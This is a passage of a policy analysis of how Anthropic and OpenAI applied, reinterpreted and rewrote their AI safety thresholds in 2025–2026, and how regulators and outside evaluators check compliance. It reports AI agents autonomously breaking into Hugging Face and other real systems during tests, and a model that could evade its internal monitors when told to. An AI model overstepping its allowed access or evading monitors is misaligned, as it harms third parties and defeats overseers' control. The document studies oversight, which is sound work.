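Precaution also stops being informative if no new model can score low enough on a test to be ruled out as dangerous. On one virology test, Anthropic used the experts' average score of 22.1% as the threshold, and even the older Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded it. A company that relied on this test alone would have to treat every later model as potentially dangerous, and would soon want a harder test or a looser rule.

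### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic again had trouble ruling out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, this time the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the policy required a written case identifying the most immediate risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report, which assesses the danger that a model might work against its developer or users. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

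That promise was a simple trigger, and Anthropic kept it. The report partly overlapped with the case that the threshold would have required, so the practical difference may have been small. But Anthropic handled uncertainty quite differently than it had in 2025, when it treated a model that might have crossed a threshold as if it had. In 2026 it declared that a model had not crossed the threshold despite similar uncertainty, and added a safeguard of its own choosing.

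It is also unclear whether the announcement met the standard of the earlier case. "Does not cross" is a weaker finding than "sufficiently far below", and a company that struggles to establish the first will presumably struggle more with the second. Anthropic may have had good evidence for its judgement, but the case shows that a precautionary rule still leaves the company to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

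### The July dispute at OpenAI

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI had promised to halt development if a model reached that level, but only to add safeguards if a model seemed likely to reach it.

After the Hugging Face incident, several critics argued that the models responsible had already reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). On a plain reading, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, since the agents had worked on their own for days and combined several unknown flaws. But he conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" might require something worse,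 such as control over the core of an operating system.

OpenAI did not answer the question directly but referred to its continuing review. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the lower High level. The post gives no separate rating for the unreleased model, which OpenAI later deactivated.

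The critics' case is stronger on the second condition. The agents planned and carried out an attack without guidance, although people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target or whether the methods were new. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual protections, but that does not weaken the critics' case, because its framework measures what a model can do without them. The evidence probably did not prove that the models were Critical, but this would have been hard to rule out, which is the test OpenAI applied to its next model two weeks later.

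OpenAI had a similar dispute in February, when critics claimed that it had skipped required protections against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. In both disputes, the company was interpreting a rule that it had to follow itself.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
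|---|---|
| After the breach in July | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access; paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week training pause, and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
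| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads were still paused.

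This was less than the halt in the framework, but OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the designation, it also believed that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the halt may never have formally applied. OpenAI made sacrifices while it was uncertain, which a strict reading of its rule did not require, but it never stopped all development of a model that it later designated Critical.

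Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still working on the promised update to its safety framework on 18 August. Staff therefore had to work out what Critical safeguards should be while deciding whether a model needed them. Anthropic had avoided this problem in 2025 by starting work on its safeguards one model early.

The evidence for the final designation was strong but not uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model had a goal, source code and standard tools, while experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended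 operating system within 12 hours.

The outside testing firm Irregular also found large improvements. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results to argue that Astra was still only High, but it rated the model Critical. The rating was not purely a burden, because it also shows cybersecurity customers how capable the model is, and Forlini notes that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

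### The terms of restart and release

OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It has described the requirements by type, such as better isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment thresholds, but an outsider would need the actual thresholds to check whether the run met them.

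For the release, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI does not name the person who ordered the August pauses or approved the restart.

The safeguards worked partly by restricting access. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme called Daybreak Blue extending access to other defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that required writing a working demonstration of an attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so restrictions meant to stop attackers also take a useful tool away from defenders without special access.

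OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements over the previous model, but they don't establish that Astra met a standard fixed in advance.

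Monitoring was the other main safeguard, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it came at a "significant compute cost". The monitor works much like the one OpenAI uses internally and can pause a task, though harm can occur before it does so. For some types of requests from software developers, it can send an alert but cannot stop the work automatically. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers told it to. The company released the model anyway, reasoning that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That argument relies on the alignment tests being right, but the monitor is supposed to catch the cases those tests miss.

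### How far the thresholds changed behaviour

Anthropic followed its rule in May 2025, but by then this took little sacrifice because the protections were ready and the company could release Opus 4 with them. This is good evidence that a threshold can get a company to prepare, as Karnofsky had hoped. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model if the protections had been six months late.

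OpenAI gave up more, reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the two-week pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. It is hard to tell what caused the pause. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and was meant to strengthen the training systems.

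The timing supports the second account. Days before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, one of its engineers said at a conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The incident therefore probably caused most of the two-week pause. The threshold more likely led to the measures specific to Astra: the monitoring of all its tool use, the halt to work that didn't meet the new security standard, and the restricted access at launch. Even these might have been weaker if OpenAI had not just learned what its models could do to another company.

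Other pressures pushed OpenAI both toward and away from a pause. It was preparing for an expected stock market listing, which gave it reasons to release a strong product and to avoid another scandal. It had also lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was slowing down while its closest rival was not.

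In these cases, the thresholds seem to have had more influence on what a company did after admitting that a model might have crossed one than on whether it made the admission. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, and OpenAI left the July question about its unreleased model unanswered. Neither company faced the much harder test of having a finished model, no recent incident, protections that were months from ready and a competitor about to launch.

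## How AI developers have rewritten their commitments

A developer that expects to reach a burdensome threshold can also change the rule first. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, with a changelog that gives its reasons. OpenAI has published two versions of its framework and announced a third. These versions are a record of what each company did with its own lessons.

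### Three days late

When Anthropic disclosed its lapses in October 2024, it also changed the relevant rules, in version 2.0. The table sets out all four.

| Rule in version 1.0 | Lapse | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Staff finished one round three days late | Test every six months |
| Use a listed set of placeholder tasks to test whether a model can act on its own | Staff used newer tasks without amending the policy, which on one reading broke the rule | The policy no longer fixes the tasks |
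| Make a serious effort to draw out a model's full ability | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps | Staff now track such gaps |
| Keep a sixfold safety margin | Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish it | Give informal estimates of how abilities will grow |

Only the lapse involving basic techniques led to stricter practice at Anthropic. In the other three cases, the company's new policy allowed what staff had already done. That was roughly the reverse of how the hospital responded after leaving a sponge inside a patient, when it blamed its staff and kept its policy.

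Anthropic had some good reasons for rewriting its commitments. It found that the three-month interval led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality, and when it overran the interval by three days, it used the time to improve its methods. It still had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Nobody knew how to establish a sixfold margin with any confidence, and a commitment that staff cannot meet falsely reassures outsiders. But a three-day overrun is a weak argument for adding three months to the interval. Anthropic could have kept the old interval and let a named person grant a two-week extension for a written reason, much as American bank regulators can grant temporary waivers.

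### From fixed tests to an overall case

Version 2.0 also dropped tests specified in advance, such as the 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Staff instead had to make an overall case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

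This revision weakened the trigger by replacing a score of 50%, which an outsider with the records can check, with "sufficiently far", which is a matter of opinion. But it also strengthened the trigger by making doubt a reason to apply protections, as it was for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

Anthropic weakened its rule on autonomy more. In 2023, a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself would have needed the next level's protections. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that abilities at that level did not require such strong protections. A modest response to an early sign is sensible if it is backed by a firmer rule, and Anthropic did add a threshold for automated AI research in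 the same version. The changelog does not record how close Anthropic's models were to the original threshold, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

A less conspicuous change concerned competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the policy's escape clause through its versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic pressed the US government to act. From then on, all of Anthropic's promises to add protections were conditional in principle.

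### Two changes before ASL-3

Anthropic's original scheme included a useful deadline. The company promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Seven weeks later, around when the old promise would have come due, it released its first model under ASL-3.

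Anthropic had done part of the work by then. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and split the threshold for automated research in two. But the company had also replaced a deadline with a promise to reconsider.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the weapons threat ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It judged that a trick that defeats the filters for everyone was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

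The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic cited nothing it had learned that month to support it. The argument would have been just as valid the previous October, when the company last revised the list of attackers the standard covered. Perhaps staff examined the footnote closely only once they had to comply with it, which is a common way to discover that a rule is badly drafted. But a company that had found it could not comply would have made the same change, and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

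### What version 3.0 gave up

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Williams and Freund list several other losses:

- Security against theft by state-backed attackers moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.
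- The threshold for automating entry-level research disappeared, along with the written safety case it required, two weeks after Anthropic's difficulty in ruling it out for Claude Opus 4.6.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons dropped off the list of risks without explanation.

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It added Risk Reports, which cover some internal models, and a roadmap of publicly stated safety goals.

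The main change was to Anthropic's starting point. Previously, it was to adopt strong protections and might lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If competitors are careless, both rules could lead to the same protections. But under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to invoke the escape clause and acknowledge the danger. Under the new one, it can continue without doing either, though it must give an explanation in the next Risk Report if it relies on the argument that its own models add little to the total risk.

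### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic defends the rewrite partly by saying that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

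The other reasons concern what one company can achieve. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company may also be unable to put some of the strongest protections in place. RAND, an American research organisation, describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

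Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper made the general case for if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. He thinks a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He considers the ASL-3 filters an example, because the policy got many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. But he saw no way to stop state-backed thieves within a couple of years without pausing development or slowing it almost as much.

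Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted judgement. If finding a model dangerous would halt the company, everyone involved has a reason to find otherwise. This argument deserves serious weight, because IndyMac's regulator helped the bank falsify its capital under just such pressure. He would separate the assessment of risk from any fixed consequence, so that staff can report honestly. Another answer, used in bank regulation, is to keep the consequence and give a second party power over the decision.

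Whether a lone pause reduces risk depends on how competitors respond. Suppose four developers each contribute one unit of risk and one of them stops, so the total falls to three. If the paused developer's customers and researchers move to the other three, and each of those then contributes a third more risk, the total returns to four. It could end up higher still if the paused developer had been doing safety research that the others relied on. If the pause alarmed governments into acting, the total could fall well below three. Nobody has good estimates of these effects, so people disagree largely on the basis of political judgement. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause today would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

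Anthropic's old rule probably became unworkable more because of the high cost of the next level of protection than because of the ambiguity the company cites. By its own account, the ambiguity mainly weakened its case for action by governments and other developers. Anthropic still protected Opus 4, at a cost it calls reasonable.

### A promise the company can revise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the critics' case at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, including when they decided whether to work for the company or support it. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits the company for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until the eve of a release that would have broken the old rule.

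There is some evidence that Anthropic employees encouraged people to see the company's safety policy as binding. When a sceptic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0, concedes that the company and many of its staff, himself included, showed poor judgement in presenting the early commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

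The central problem, according to the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is that Anthropic cited unfavourable circumstances as its reason for withdrawing this commitment, and those are the circumstances in which people want to rely on one. He also suspects that voluntary promises helped companies argue against stricter laws. Thomas replies that the early policies were meant to make such laws more likely by showing that the rules worked in practice. He adds that it was useful to discover how hard it is to write precise thresholds years ahead, before a legislature had made them compulsory.

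Mowshowitz concludes that readers should treat the new policy's commitments as statements of intent. He expects the developer to justify almost any release by arguing that other developers are worse. Painter of METR likes the new emphasis on public risk reporting but worries that danger could now rise gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

The critics are right that a promise the company's own directors can withdraw gives outsiders little protection when they most need it. Changing the old policy required the board's approval, and the board gave it. Such promises still have some use, since Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections under one.

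Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but write in a personal capacity, take a middle position. They disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. The loss of the promise troubles them less than it does other critics, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

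They still think Anthropic could have made stricter commitments with little sacrifice, for instance by guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Their list of options leaves out a smaller promise, such as a fixed 30-day delay whenever a model might have crossed a threshold. A single company could probably keep that promise even in a race, and outsiders could check it.

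### Narrowing the research threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for automated research at models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning. This is probably the harder condition to meet, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Version 3.4, from July, excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

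In both clarifications, Anthropic resolved an ambiguity by choosing the reading under which the rule applies later. It says this is what it meant all along, and it published its reasons each time. Other revisions from the same months added checks. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose whenever it removes something from a public Risk Report. However, version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

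### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz concedes that the lower levels had little practical effect but thinks they helped people see how models were developing. Low and Medium could have served as the early, less demanding signals that banking regulators lacked.

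The same revision introduced OpenAI's marginal-risk clause on competitors' releases. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the revision as the framework's first update since 2023. Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause six months earlier. Because several frameworks contain such clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules at more than one company. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the competitor, but its minimum level of protection can still fall as the competitor's does. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better protections helps counter this.

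On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Axios reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching the thresholds it describes. OpenAI wants the new version to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

OpenAI's interim changes made its practice stricter, although the timing invites suspicion. Eleven days earlier, the company had said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the existing framework called for a halt at that level. Before the changes, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its best models and their main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Constantin summarises chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unmonitored because the company had underestimated what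 the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for a much wider range of work. It also rated Astra as Critical under the old framework in September, without waiting for a new definition.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 18 November it released *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to deployment. The most important question about the new framework will be whether it keeps the instruction to halt development and, if not, what replaces it.

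### When the owner's post disappears

A company can also weaken a trigger without editing it, by reorganising the people who operate it. OpenAI may have done this in July 2026, when, according to the Financial Times, it disbanded its Preparedness team. The company disputes that account. A spokesperson told Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin notes that in both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

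The 2023 framework, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had the team run the tests and compile reports for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, so the reported change left the decision-maker in place. But it raised doubts about who would give leadership the information it needs to decide, and who would notice a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to interfere with its own training.

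Losing the people who measure can do more damage than losing the person who decides. If the company with the coding assistant abolished the post of head of deployment, the trigger would still work because it includes a deputy and a default action. But if the company disbanded the team that maintains the log check, no alert would ever go off, so the four hours would never begin and the records would show no violation of the trigger.

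A developer can guard against both cases when it writes the trigger. It can specify that an abolished post's duties pass to a named superior until the company reassigns them, and that any reassignment counts as a change to the trigger and needs the usual approval. It can also specify that a missing test result counts as crossing the threshold. Managers who reorganise a team would then have to keep its tests running.

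### Retroactive commitments

One proposal calls for "retroactive" if-then commitments, which would avoid the problem of revision because they don't depend on the rules companies actually wrote. A developer would ask what conditions a careful person would have set a few years ago, check whether they have since been met, and act accordingly. Someone writing in 2020, for example, might have called for a pause if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in some form, so on this view developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed.

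The proposal addresses people's tendency to get used to each new ability, which can make behaviour that would have alarmed them in 2020 look like a routine bug by 2026. A rule written before the money was at stake might correct for that.

But nobody can know what an imaginary author would have written. People who choose the conditions today already know which ones have come true, so their choices are prone to hindsight bias. Early thresholds can also be wrong, as Anthropic concluded about its 2023 rule on autonomy.

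Developers could get much of the benefit from rules that already exist. Anthropic could state in each Risk Report what versions 1.0 and 2.2 would have required for the same models. It would not have to follow the old versions, but readers could see how much the rules had changed and what the company had gained as a result.

### Learning or loosening

Companies should revise rules that turn out to be wrong, so a revision alone proves nothing. Four questions help to tell whether a company has learned something or merely made its rule easier to follow:

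1. When did the change come? A revision soon after new evidence is more credible than one just before a launch.
2. Does the new rule permit more? If it is stricter, the company has less to explain.
3. Who approved it? Approval means more from someone who does not benefit from the looser rule.
4. Was the old rule about to bind? If so, the company had a reason to change it whether or not the rule was wrong.

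The table applies three of these questions to the main revisions.

| Change | Timing | Permits more? | Was the old rule about to bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tests every six months instead of three | After a late round of tests | Yes | It had just done so |
| Anthropic: no deadline for defining the next level's tests | Seven weeks before the first ASL-3 release | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: sophisticated insiders excluded | Eight days before that release | Yes | Yes |
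| OpenAI: clause on competitors' releases | First update since 2023 | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic: no general promise to pause | Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision | Yes | Perhaps within two years |
| Anthropic: Trust may request outside reviews | Two months after version 3.0 | No | No |
| Anthropic: narrower research threshold | During 2026, after questions about the wording | Yes | Unclear |
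| OpenAI: wider compulsory monitoring | Weeks after the Hugging Face breach | No | No such rule existed |

These cases differ little in who approves the changes, because each company's own directors or executives approve them and nobody outside the company has to consent.

The answers are grounds for suspicion, but they are not conclusive. Every answer about the test interval looks bad, yet the longer interval may have produced better tests. The pause promise ended just after an awkward decision about Opus 4.6, but Thomas recalls early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, so that decision cannot have prompted the change. The narrowing of the security standard is harder to defend, because the company changed the requirement just before it took effect and cited no new evidence.

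A developer could make its revisions easier to trust by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have excluded insiders from its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to release Opus 4 under the old standard, delay the release, or publicly admit it was making an exception.

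## Who checks that a trigger was obeyed

A developer could also break a promise to delay looser rules for six months. A trigger will hold when obeying it is against the company's interests only if someone can find out that the company ignored it and the company loses something as a result. Legislators have begun to set penalties, and a few non-profit research groups have begun to examine the companies' internal practices.

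### Publishing a framework and following it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made voluntary frameworks enforceable by the state. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that covers its capability thresholds, protections, use of outside assessors and response to serious incidents. It must then comply with that framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

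New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act is the binding law, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with it. The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web. Signatories agree to write a framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office.

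| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework, with limited redactions | The framework, with limited redactions | A summary, where publishing one helps to manage the risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
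| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws sets the thresholds. A developer in California must describe how it defines them, but it can comply without setting a time limit or a default action. It can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, since a company that writes "may" instead of "will" has made no definite commitment that it could breach. Anthropic separated its binding commitments from its goals and recommendations eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but according to Drake Thomas, discussion of such a change began before the California legislature passed the bill.

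### What a fine would reach

The next table applies SB 53 to several ways a developer could fail to obey a trigger. The answers are based on the statute's text, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| What the developer does | Could California fine it? |
|---|---|
| Releases a model without protections that its framework requires | Yes, for failing to follow its framework |
| States that it followed the framework when it did not | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
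| Loosens the rule, publishes its reasons, then releases the model | No |
| Decides on thin evidence that a model is below a threshold | Probably not, if the framework leaves that judgement to the company |
| Releases a model after promising only to "strongly consider" a pause | No |
| Misses a deadline that it announced in a blog post, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit | Unclear, unless the framework includes the rule |
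| Ignores the invented trigger for deleted files | Almost certainly not, because the required framework concerns catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The law is therefore strongest against a developer that breaks a clear rule still in effect. Reinterpreting a threshold or revising it beforehand, which developers did more often in 2025 and 2026, mostly remains legal.

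The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the case better, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met it because those reports are confidential.

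California's maximum fine is also small for companies of this size, at 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover. If withdrawing a model cost $5 million a day, the fine would equal less than five hours of withdrawal. A European fine could be far larger, since 3% of a €20 billion turnover is €600 million. An investigation may cost a company more than the penalty, and The Next Web reports that California's attorney general is looking into the Hugging Face breach.

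State officials also have leverage over OpenAI through commitments that attorneys general secured when they supervised the company's restructuring. These commitments keep its non-profit parent in control of safety decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the parent is not exercising this oversight and may lack the staff to do so, though it concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

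### Six days at OpenAI

Regulators can punish a breach only if someone establishes the facts. METR proposed a way to do this on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) summarises the plan. Developers would log every case in which agents defy their users or developers, and independent researchers would lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst cases. METR had already counted 44 such incidents at four companies.

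METR and Redwood Research investigated in August. OpenAI first allowed them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The table compares what METR had called for with what the two groups received.

| METR's proposal in July | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers |
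| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | OpenAI arranged conversations |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed scope |

Redwood Research says the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact their report. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they could not confirm its claims.

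These limits matter more for checking triggers than for studying AI behaviour. The transcripts show in detail what the agents did, but the decision to let the test continue on 27 June fell outside the main week, and the quality of the company's response was out of scope. An investigator checking whether a trigger was obeyed would have started with that decision and the response. Still, the access was unusual, and Redwood Research calls it an excellent precedent.

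Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents that a developer missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were later assembling files METR had asked for when they found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

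### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, covers the danger that misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

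The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic concluded. However, they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. They had seen examples left out of the public report, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that report would suppose.

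Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's finding is the most useful kind of outside check, because a second party with good access examined the same condition and reached a less reassuring conclusion. But it came 16 weeks after the date in question, and METR's opinion doesn't oblige anyone to act. In bank regulation, the FDIC's disagreement can stop a regulator from keeping a failing bank open. METR's finding would have had a similar effect if Anthropic's policy treated a named reviewer's judgment of "plausible" as enough for a precautionary activation.

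A review can still change a document. METR published a review of the February report, then an updated one that took account of revisions Anthropic planned. METR (2026) expected the public report to include those revisions and promised another review if the final wording affected its opinion.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason: outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

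Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. The company compares the team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside the largest banks. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives further terms, including company laptops and office space.

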